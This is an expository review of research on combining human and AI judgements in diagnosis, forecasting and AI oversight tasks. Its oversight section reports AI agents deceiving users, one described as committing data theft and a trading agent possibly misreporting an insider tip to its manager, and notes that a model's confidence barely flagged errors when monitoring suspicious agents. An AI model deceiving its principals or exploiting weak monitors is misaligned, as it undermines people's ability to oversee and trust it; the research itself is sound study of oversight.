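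One reason may be that the AI copied the clinicians. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial. The AI's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the AI answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A pooling rule would count those repeated diagnoses as independent support.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, keep the answers separate and spend human time only where it is needed. A person and an AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. For questions with two possible answers, suppose people are right with probability h, the AI with probability m, and all errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

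h² + 2hm(1−h).

If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, the tree is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote of three people. It needs 1.29 people per case on average, while a human vote that stops once two people agree needs 2.32. The tree outperforms the AI alone until the AI's accuracy passes 94%. Berger and colleagues show that if people's decisions are highly correlated with each other and with the AI's, the tree can't beat both the AI and the human vote. On six existing datasets, including two on skin cancer but none on open-ended diagnosis, the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the human vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

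### Whether physicians still add something

The models in the PNAS study date from 2023 and early 2024, and the gap between models and physicians has since widened. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared them on 150 primary-care cases. Claude Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of diagnostic tests and examinations, and physicians scored 66.9. Opus's work was poor or very poor in 4.7% of cases, and the physicians' in 20.7%. If these failures were unrelated, a physician could correct Opus in at most 3.7% of all cases. When only one of them did poorly, it would be the physician about five times out of six, so a rule for combining their answers would need good evidence to choose the physician's over Opus's.

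Physicians would be able to correct fewer of a model's errors if they tended to make the same ones. Suppose a new model lists the correct diagnosis 90% of the time and a physician still does so 51% of the time. If their errors correlate at a phi of 0.3, as in the PNAS data, the physician would list a correct diagnosis that the model missed in only 0.6% of all cases. At a phi of 0.1, the figure would be 3.6%.

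Some 2026 results suggest that people still help. *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) reports that models outperformed clinicians on real paediatric cases, especially on rare diseases, in tests by researchers at the Hospital Sant Joan de Déu in Barcelona. The best result, 94.3%, came from combining the AI with human expertise. But the AI also had extended clinical information in that setup, which may account for some of the improvement.

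Physicians may have the most to add early in a case. Fierce Healthcare reports in *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* that researchers at Mass General Brigham tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Grok 4 and other models. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. According to the lead researcher, Arya Rao, the models struggle at the start of a case, when there is little information. The PNAS vignettes mostly skip that stage. A rule that relies on the lower-ranked diagnoses in a model's list would be less accurate if those diagnoses are poor.

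None of these results measures how far the errors of current models and physicians overlap. Amoei and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one has published such a measurement for a hospital's own cases. They propose that, before adopting a model, hospitals record the unaided clinician's answer and the model's answer for each case and count how often both are wrong. For example, they suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

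The best model in the PNAS study would fail that test, with about 1.4 times as many shared misses as expected by chance, yet pooling its diagnoses with a physician's gave better results than either alone. The limit is too strict as a test of whether combining helps, though it does show when a hospital can't count on independent errors. Applying it also takes a lot of data, because Amoei and colleagues require the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit. If a clinician errs on 9.5% of cases, a model errs on 7.5%, and their errors are independent, the pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

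## Combining human and language-model forecasts when the model's quality is uncertain

Forecasters often can't collect thousands of cases and count how often they and a model are wrong together, as a hospital can with its doctors. The events they predict may be months or years away, and by then a newer model will have replaced the one they tested. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a forecaster in this position can still be sure of gaining from a model's predictions.

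### What the forecaster knows

Let θ be the quantity to predict, such as the size of an experiment's effect. The human's forecast is φH and the model's is φAI. All three are measured as deviations from their averages. The forecaster wants to minimize the mean squared error.

The forecaster knows from past experience how their own forecasts relate to θ. They can also find out how the model's forecasts relate to their own, since asking the model takes little effort. But they don't know the covariance of φAI and θ, which measures how well the model's forecasts track the truth. For example, a scientist can ask a model about hundreds of possible experiments in an afternoon, but has to run the experiments to learn which predictions were right.

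Byun and Wilder describe this ignorance by an uncertainty set, the range of values the forecaster considers possible for the unknown covariance. They look for a rule that uses the model and is never less accurate than the human alone for any value in that range. To make the comparison fair, they first calibrate the human's forecasts, so that the best prediction from φH alone is φH itself. Someone whose forecasts are usually twice as extreme as they should be would halve them before combining.

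### A cautious correction to the human forecast

Part of the model's forecast may repeat what the human's forecast already predicts. The rule removes this part and keeps the remainder:

r = φAI − [Cov(φH, φAI) / Var(φH)]·φH.

It then adds a multiple b of the remainder to the human's forecast, giving φH + b·r. Compared with the human alone, the mean squared error changes by

b²·Var(r) − 2b·Cov(r, θ).

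If the remainder r tends to rise and fall with the truth θ, a small positive b lowers the error. The best choice is b = Cov(r, θ)/Var(r), but the forecaster doesn't know this covariance. If they know it is at least some positive number q, setting b = q/Var(r) lowers the error by at least q²/Var(r). If a better model makes the covariance larger than q, the error falls further, though not as far as it would with the best b.

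To find out when such a q exists, Byun and Wilder split the covariance into two parts:

Cov(r, θ) = Cov(φAI, θ)·Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) − Cov(φH, φAI|θ).

The bar means "once θ is known", so Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) is the share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is noise. The last term is the covariance of the two forecasters' errors, where an error is the difference between a forecast and that forecaster's average forecast for the same θ.

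Suppose the forecaster believes that the model's covariance with the truth is at least δ, a positive number. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the last term can't reduce the total, so the remainder's covariance with the truth is at least δ times the ratio. This is positive, and a safe b exists. If the errors may be positively correlated, let γ be the highest error covariance that the forecaster considers possible. A positive multiple of the model's forecast is then sure to help if and only if

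γ < δ·Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH).

For example, when δ is 0.4, γ must stay below 0.2 if half the variation in the human's forecasts is noise, and below 0.04 if only a tenth is. When the human's forecasts are precise, the model has little to correct, so even a small shared error can outweigh the benefit of the correction.

Because the human is calibrated, the condition simplifies to δ > Cov(φH, φAI). This means the model's forecast must covary more with the truth than with the human's forecast, even in the worst case. The forecaster already knows the covariance between the two forecasts. The table shows what the rule guarantees when δ is 0.4 and the variances are 1 for θ, 0.5 for the human's forecast and 0.68 for the model's. The human alone has an error of 0.50.

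| Covariance of human and model forecasts | Highest error covariance γ | Multiple b | Error guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |

Assuming negatively correlated errors, which Byun and Wilder emphasise, is a strong claim about the model. In the third row, the errors have a covariance of zero or less only if the model's covariance with the truth is at least 0.6, whereas the combination is sure to help if the model's covariance with the truth exceeds 0.3.

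In their proofs and simulations, they add a multiple of φAI rather than of the remainder. The condition stays the same, but the guaranteed gain shrinks to q²/Var(φAI). When the two forecasts correlate at 0.9, this is less than a fifth of the gain guaranteed by using the remainder.

### Why uncertainty rules out gains that knowledge allows

If the forecaster knew the joint distribution of the human forecast, the model's forecast and the truth, almost any new information in the model's forecast would help. The part of the model's forecast that can't be predicted from the human forecast would only have to be correlated with the truth. Even a negative correlation would help, because the forecaster could give that part a negative weight.

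The forecaster may not know which sign b should have. Suppose the human and model forecasts in the example have a covariance of 0.5, and the model's covariance with the truth is either 0.4 or 0.6. The remainder's covariance with the truth is then −0.1 or 0.1. A forecaster who knew which could lower the error from 0.50 to 0.44. Using the same multiple with the wrong sign would raise it to 0.67. Ignoring the model is the only rule that never does worse than the human.

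As with two numerical estimates, the model should get a positive weight as long as the error correlation is below the human's error standard deviation divided by the model's. This is always true when the human is noisier. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, Byun and Wilder's rule improved on the human only when the human's errors were larger than the model's, and the improvement was large when they were much larger. They see this as a move towards automation, since the rule helps mainly when the person is the weaker judge.

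Requiring that the rule never do worse than the human is strict. A forecaster who can assign probabilities to the possible values of the unknown covariance can average over those values, and will then gain on average from any remainder whose expected covariance with the truth isn't zero. Byun and Wilder's framework allows such averaging, but their guarantee is for people who don't trust any single set of probabilities about the model.

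The rule can also be extended to choices such as whether to fund an experiment that pays off only if θ exceeds a threshold. Raising the expected value of θ may not make success more likely if the standard deviation also shrinks. If the threshold is 1 and the human's forecast leaves θ with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of success is 16%. A favourable remainder might raise the mean to 0.2 but shrink the standard deviation to 0.7, and the chance of success would fall to 13%. The cautious rule therefore overrides the human only when bounds on this chance favour doing so for every model quality in the forecaster's range.

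### Tests with GPT-5

Byun and Wilder checked how much human and model errors overlap in two collections of forecasts. The first comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gathers questions about future events from prediction markets and public datasets. Language models, ordinary people and superforecasters, who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments, then answer the questions. Byun and Wilder used 7,383 human forecasts on 181 of these questions and had GPT-5 forecast the same ones.

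The second collection covers 43 survey experiments from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a project that runs studies for academics. Other researchers had already asked people to predict the size of each effect, and Byun and Wilder added predictions from GPT-5-mini.

They also tried prompts meant to make the model err differently. In one, they asked the model to predict the human error and correct for it. In others, they told it to reason differently from its first attempt, to reason differently from a person, or to disregard the background information. In the contrarian prompt, they asked for a deliberately unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The table gives the results for the ordinary and contrarian prompts, with the human's error measured after calibration.

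| Task and prompt | Error correlation | Error of human alone | Error of combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| TESS, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| TESS, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

On ForecastBench, halving the error correlation lowered the combined error by less than 1%. On TESS, the combination improved on the human by about 3% with the ordinary prompt and 6% with the contrarian one. That comparison covers only 43 studies and has no uncertainty range for the difference, so the extra gain could be due to chance. Of the twelve pairings of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on TESS made the correlation negative. Asking GPT-5 to correct the human error on ForecastBench raised the correlation to 0.995.

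The way the rule is built helps explain why such prompts achieve so little. Suppose a prompt makes the model subtract some multiple of the human's forecast from its own. The error correlation falls, perhaps below zero, but the remainder r does not change, because the rule removes everything the human's forecast predicts. A prompt helps only if it brings out information about θ that the human's forecast lacks. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models for this purpose.

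There was also little room for improvement on TESS, because GPT-5-mini's squared error was more than five times the calibrated human's. These tests may understate the possible gain from combining very similar forecasts if they added a multiple of the model's forecast itself, as the simulations did.

### Why yes/no outcomes raise the error correlation

The correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench is much less informative than it looks. Most forecasting questions have yes-or-no outcomes, which researchers score as 1 or 0. Suppose two forecasters assess events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and each misjudges this chance by 10 points, up or down at random and independently of the other. Both forecasts will be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors always have the same sign. The outcomes have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and each forecaster's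 misjudgement adds only 0.01 to the variance of that forecaster's errors. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95, even though their misjudgements are independent.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) distinguishes between treating a forecast as an estimate of an event's true probability and treating it as an estimate of the outcome itself. An error means something different in each case. Byun and Wilder's theorem can use the outcome as θ, but then its error covariance compares forecasts among events with the same outcome. This removes the variation in the outcome, which a plain correlation of errors (forecast minus outcome) includes.

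The difference is large for good forecasters too. Suppose two calibrated forecasters each have a mean squared error of 0.15 on questions that resolve "yes" half the time. If their forecasts are independent once the outcome is known, the theorem's error covariance is zero, but the plain correlation between their errors is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and described the three as "a single oracle with noise". But calibrated forecasters as accurate as these models would have an error correlation of about 0.70 on evenly split questions even if the outcome were the only thing their errors had in common. The 0.77 correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that the models resemble each other, though they probably do.

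One alternative is to compare the stated probabilities directly, as *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did for five models on 113 questions. The best team of five forecasts came from four different models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models, and leaving it out weakened the team more than leaving out any other. Differences between forecasts are useful only if they are in the direction of the truth, so this measure can't replace checking forecasts against outcomes.

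The raw errors on ForecastBench raise a further doubt. For probabilities, the mean squared error is the Brier score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Byun and Wilder report 0.514 for the humans before calibration and 0.451 for GPT-5. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, the median forecast on this benchmark scored 0.145 for the public and 0.111 for superforecasters. Individuals do worse than medians, but it seems implausible that they would do twice as badly as someone who always says 50%.

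Byun and Wilder's appendix defines errors in the simulated data as the noise added to the truth, but it doesn't define them for the two benchmarks or explain the 0.514. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the scoring would produce numbers of this size, since a calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of 0.154 would then get 1 − 3 × 0.154 = 0.538. A swap would also explain why telling GPT-5 to be contrarian cut its raw error from 0.451 to 0.216. This is speculative, and another difference in coding might also fit. A swap would make the correlation of 0.963 too high, but it shouldn't affect the errors after calibration, because fitting a line to the outcomes undoes it. The finding that the combination barely improved on the calibrated human is therefore more reliable than the correlation.

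### Forecasts that improved with a weaker model

Past outcomes can show directly whether a model's disagreements tend to correct the existing forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) built a combination rule on this idea in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* If the existing forecast is g and the model's is f, moving from g towards f helps when the outcome is usually on the same side of g as f. For a calibrated g, this is equivalent to Byun and Wilder's remainder having a positive covariance with the truth.

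The test of the rule used 4,974 yes/no questions. Most had existing forecasts from prediction markets or human crowds, and about a tenth had forecasts from statistical models. Four language models made their own forecasts without searching for news or seeing the existing forecasts. The rule used resolved questions to set each model's weight separately for each source of existing forecasts. For sources with little history, it relied more on the overall weights.

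The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, a quarter worse than the calibrated existing forecasts at 0.0757. Adding the models to those forecasts still improved their score to 0.0732, a gain of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

The gain depended on which existing forecast the model was combined with. On the prediction market Manifold, the Brier score fell from 0.0731 to 0.0694, but on Polymarket it hardly changed. Within the markets and crowds, the models' total weight dropped from 0.20 on the questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 on those with the most. A large crowd's forecast probably already reflects most of the information a language model has, though Tiwari and colleagues caution that the link between participation and weight is only an association. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved what it could add.

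The models made these forecasts after the events, which leaves some risk that their training data contained the answers. Tiwari and colleagues reduced this risk by using only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's knowledge cutoff. The gain was similar on a separate set of 1,173 later questions, but its confidence interval included zero.

In the *AIA Forecaster* report, combining an AI system's forecasts with those of a busy prediction market also did better than using either alone. On 1,610 questions from that market, the AI system scored 0.1258 and the market scored 0.1106.

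Weights learned on some topics may not work well on others. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination of human and model forecasts on all topics but one, then applied it to the remaining topic. For TESS experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was 0.0029, compared with 0.0005 when they fitted the weights on that same topic. For ForecastBench questions about closing prices, the weights from other topics did better, with an error of 0.178 compared with 0.343, perhaps because they were fitted on more data. A forecaster moving into a new field can't tell in advance whether weights from other fields will do better or worse than weights fitted in the new one.

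### A tournament that the best model won alone

Combining can also fail when the model is the stronger judge. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so the outcome was unknown. The people and models read the same summaries of about 500 words. The models judged every pair of projects in both orders, 346 managers each judged a share of the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

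Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's ranking and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67, and no human-model pair outperformed Gemini alone.

Csaszar and colleagues gave both judges equal weight, which overweights the weaker one, but better weights would hardly have helped. The three figures imply a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's ranking and Gemini's. This is close to the ratio of their accuracies (0.45/0.74, or 0.61), and when the correlation equals that ratio, the weaker judge adds nothing. The best possible weights would therefore have left the result at about 0.74. The investors had no information that Gemini lacked, unlike the markets and crowds in Tiwari and colleagues' data, whose forecasters could follow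 the news while the models could not.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and the researchers identified Gemini as the best of some twenty models only after the results came in. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' accuracy correlated at only 0.54 with their accuracy in the first. Someone choosing a model beforehand could easily have picked a weaker one, and a person might have improved its forecasts more than Gemini's.

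## Choosing between human and model answers on AI safety judgements

A person can add little to a much stronger model, so combining the two should help most on tasks where they are about equally accurate. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for such tasks among the judgements people make when they oversee AI systems, such as whether an answer is true or whether an AI agent is deceiving its user. They then tested rules that choose either the human's or the model's answer for each item.

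### Tasks that people and models both get wrong

The researchers searched more than forty existing datasets for ones where a screening model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. The most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that models did too well on it. The results therefore come from tasks chosen to be hard for models, and people would probably find fewer errors to correct in oversight work generally.

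The final collection has 3,957 items from eight datasets in six domains: factual questions, users' preferences between two replies, unsafe instructions to household robots, deception by AI systems, reasoning puzzles, and bias. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters recruited online. Three raters answered each item alone, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The human committee's answer was the most common answer among the three. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each model's answer was the most common of its five attempts.

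### Opportunity and risk

Without assistance, the human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items on which the human is right and the model wrong, and the risk as the share on which the model is right and the human wrong. With Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Both judges were right on another 49.8% of items and wrong on the remaining 22.0%.

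Oracle accuracy is therefore 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0%. The human's accuracy is the share on which both are right plus the opportunity, while the model's is the same share plus the risk. The better judge is therefore the one with the larger addition, and the oracle's gain over that judge is the smaller one:

oracle accuracy − accuracy of the better judge = min(opportunity, risk).

In this case the gain is 12.7 points. A real router gains a point over the model for each point of opportunity it sends to the human, and loses a point for each point of risk. If it sends the human 60% of the opportunity and 40% of the risk, it gains 7.6 points and loses 6.2, so it is only 1.4 points more accurate than Sonnet.

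Shared errors had already reduced the opportunity. If people's errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, people would have been right on 62.5% of the items Sonnet got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. Even so, people complemented each model better than the other model did, although they were slightly less accurate than either model. On the held-out items, phi was 0.41 for human-model pairs and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Oracle accuracy was 78% to 79% when either model was paired with people and 74.9% when the two models were paired.

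Some of the apparent corrections may be mistakes in the answer key, because the researchers required reference answers to be only 90% accurate. They read one transcript on which raters seemed to have been wrong to follow a model's verdict that an agent was behaving suspiciously, and found the data theft the model had described.

### What the routers gained

Shi and colleagues tried three main routing policies. One chose whichever of the human and the model was more confident. Another chose the human whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used the confidence of both to predict how likely each was to be right, then chose the one more likely to be right. They combined these policies with different measures of the model's confidence, ways of calibrating it, datasets, and pairings of models with assisted or unassisted raters, which gave 260 configurations.

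Even with the policy that did best on the test items in each configuration, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source. That benchmark is demanding because the better source can be the human on one dataset and the model on another. The table shows this comparison by domain for Sonnet and unassisted raters, using the policy that follows the more confident judge. The figures are percentages of the held-out items, with datasets in the same domain combined.

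| Domain | Items | Humans | Sonnet | Router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1,467 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 85 |
| Unsafe robot instructions | 511 | 85 | 78 | 79 | 88 |
| Deception | 477 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 67 |
| Preferences between replies | 412 | 46 | 53 | 52 | 70 |
| Reasoning | 238 | 40 | 49 | 47 | 61 |
| Bias | 58 | 38 | 84 | 79 | 91 |
| All | 3,163 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 79 |

The router raised accuracy from 67.0% with Sonnet alone to 67.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. It did best on one set of factual questions that required a web search, where it captured nearly half of the possible gain. It did badly on the robot instructions. People were clearly better than Sonnet on these, but Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the router followed Sonnet when both judges were unanimous. With hindsight, using people for the robot instructions and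 Sonnet for everything else would have scored about 68.1%, slightly more than the router.

Part of the gap between the router and the oracle comes from luck that no router could exploit. If two people answer yes/no questions by tossing coins, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but any rule for choosing between them will be right only 50% of the time. The preference and deception items have two possible answers, and both people and Sonnet scored close to 50% on them. These items account for more than a third of the opportunity in the table. Some of the human corrections on these items probably reflect real insight, but oracle accuracy doesn't distinguish them from lucky guesses.

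*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping group, found an even smaller gain. The researchers collected 1,886 items on knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception, dropped 300 that the model found too easy, and tested their routers on 952 of the rest. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of these, human committees on 49.9%, and the best router on 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain is about four items, and the researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the routers used the model's answer on at least 93%.

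Shi and colleagues also turned the patterns from that earlier study into written instructions for a language model, which decided who should answer each question. For example, the instructions assigned questions that a web search could settle to people. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router was about one point less accurate than the model alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The kinds of questions on which people did better in one collection poorly predicted where they would do better in the next.

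### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Routing depends on discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers call this metacognitive sensitivity. A calibrated model can still give every item the same confidence, in which case a router with a confidence threshold can only send the human every item or none. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for constant confidence.

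Calibration still matters when a router compares two judges, because 80% confidence has to mean the same thing for both. But recalibration can't make a confidence score separate right answers from wrong ones if it doesn't already. Xu and colleagues found an extreme case on 306 transcripts, where the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. They tried 39 ways of computing the model's confidence, with and without recalibration. The best AUROC was 0.523, barely above chance, even though that score's average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 5.3 percentage points. On the broader benchmark, a similar score had an AUROC of 0.809.

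In the larger study, Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement among the human raters had 0.64. After correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points when the datasets were pooled, but 14 to 18 points within individual datasets. Pooling can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a model that always states 65% confidence looks calibrated on an equal mix of factual questions and deception items if it is right on 85% of the factual questions and 45% of the deception items.

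By a rough calculation, using confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.73 to decide which items go to people could raise accuracy by about 3.5 points, little more than a quarter of the oracle's gain. The calculation assumes that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. It also assumes that, both among the items Sonnet gets right and among those it gets wrong, people find the ones Sonnet is unsure of no harder than the rest. The best threshold would then send people 58% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, and the gain follows from an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5%.

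The second assumption is often false, which may be one reason the routers gained less than this. On items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, when people and Sonnet disagreed, people were right more often on cultural knowledge questions (33 to 17), while Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11). Low confidence shows that the model may be wrong, but a router also has to estimate whether the person is more likely to be right.

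Routing worked when confidence met both requirements. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat overstated, though a range of thresholds improved on the AI alone. The same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy in a later round with more practised raters.

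### How assistance changed people's errors

Better human answers should help a router, but only if the improvement is on items the model gets wrong. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, raters saw Sonnet's top three answers in random order, each with a short explanation. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the others to the rater.

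Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of the human committees fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when raters saw its candidate answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. On the items the models got right, it rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points with the subtasks.

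With the candidate answers, the opportunity therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and oracle accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.4%. These figures imply that phi between the human committees and Sonnet rose from 0.39 to 0.62. After people saw Sonnet's suggestions, their errors resembled Sonnet's about as closely as Gemini's errors did.

When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on one set of deception items and 16% of the time on the preference items. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so the explanations may have persuaded them. In one item, a trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider's tip. The answer key labels this report honest, as did all three unassisted raters. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, though with less confidence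 on average. Sonnet's confidence on this item was low enough that a threshold router would have sent it to the humans, but that would have helped only if they hadn't seen Sonnet's suggestions.

These comparisons are observational, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random. Only eleven people supplied the unassisted answers on the robot instructions, so a few careful raters could account for much of the difference on that task. A difference in ability wouldn't easily explain the overall pattern, though, because a weaker group should do worse both when the model is right and when it is wrong. Each kind of assistance also came from only one model, so the results can't show whether candidate answers are a worse kind of assistance than subtasks.

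The experiments by Jain and colleagues also suggest that showing raters a model's conclusions makes them less accurate when the model is wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unassisted raters on sentences it had misjudged. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had judged correctly (79.3% compared with 71.3%), and no worse on the others (64.0% compared with 61.5%). When the researchers sent the 280 low-confidence sentences to a majority vote of people with this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part. In the later round, unassisted raters had improved and the evidence no longer helped significantly.

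Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed people the model's two most likely answers. On items where the model was unsure, people improved by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and only the first gain was statistically significant. People did not get worse on the model's errors, but they learned to correct few of them.

### Whether AI makes different people's errors more alike

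If several people consult the same model, their errors may also become more alike, which reduces the value of asking a second person. Spiro describes AI help with forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one source. In the data from Shi and colleagues, voting helped less when raters had seen a model's suggestions. On the questions about cultural knowledge, a committee of three was 10.8 points more accurate than an individual when raters worked without the model, but only 4.7 points more accurate when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. We would expect this if the suggestions led several raters to the same wrong answer.

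Human forecasters show a similar effect without AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares members of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs given the same training shared no more errors than pairs given different training. The project assigned training at random but perhaps not teams, so people with similar views may have ended up on the same team.

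Two randomised experiments on lung cancer diagnosis suggest the opposite. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical novices read CT scans with or without an AI's estimates. The researchers then simulated committees in which a third person settles disagreements between two others, and measured how far each committee's accuracy fell short of what independent errors would give. The shortfall was 0.06 for novices without AI, 0.02 for those who used it while diagnosing (whether or not they had also trained with it), and 0.07 for those who had it only in training.

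In the second experiment, novices used the AI for their first fifteen cases and diagnosed the next fifteen alone. On the later cases, they were more accurate than the control group and their errors were less similar, with the committee penalty falling from 0.06 to 0.03. He and colleagues suggest that practising with the AI helped people refine their own ways of reading scans. The novices also disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions about two thirds of the time, so they were not simply copying it. But the experiments measured how much people's errors overlapped with each other's, not with the AI's. People could therefore make less similar errors and still become less able to correct the AI.

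### Blending instead of routing

Shi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues all tested routing, so their results don't show how well a blend of human and model answers would do. The difference between routing and blending matters little for yes/no questions. When two judges disagree, a blend has to return one of their answers, so it can beat oracle accuracy only by overruling them when they agree. The policy that predicted each judge's chance of being right from both confidence scores is already close to a blend on such questions. With Sonnet and unassisted raters, it scored 68.0% over all items, compared with 67.9% for following the more confident judge.

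With more than two answers to choose from, a blend can also use second choices, as the pool of doctors and language models did. Suppose two raters say A and one says B, while the model says C in three of its five attempts and B in the other two. The human committee's answer is A and the model's is C, so a router must choose between them. Adding the vote shares instead gives B 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.73, ahead of A with 0.67 and C with 0.60. The factual questions, where routing already helped most, would be a good place to try this, since Shi and colleagues have three human and five model answers for each.

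*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used logistic regression to blend people's and language models' judgements, weighted by confidence. Adding people consistently improved the team even though they were less accurate than the models. According to the paper, this requires well-calibrated confidence and judges who find different tasks difficult. GPT-5-mini's confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on the deception transcripts, so a blend weighted by that confidence would face the same problem as a router.

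## Penalising shared errors in training

Routers and blends work with whatever errors the model already makes. Byun and Wilder's prompts mostly failed to make GPT-5 err differently from people, and they call for new training objectives. The most direct objective adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's errors coincide with a partner's. Researchers developed this idea in the 1990s for groups of neural networks.

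### Negative correlation learning

Suppose M networks estimate the same number t. Network i answers fi, and the group's answer is the plain average f̄. Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1995 that

(f̄ − t)² = average of (fi − t)² − average of (fi − f̄)².

To see why, write each error fi − t as (fi − f̄) + (f̄ − t) and square it. The cross terms cancel when averaged, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average of (fi − f̄)² is called the ambiguity, and it measures how much the networks disagree. If two networks answer 8 and 13 and the truth is 10, their squared errors average 6.5, the ambiguity is 6.25, and the group's squared error is the difference, 0.25.

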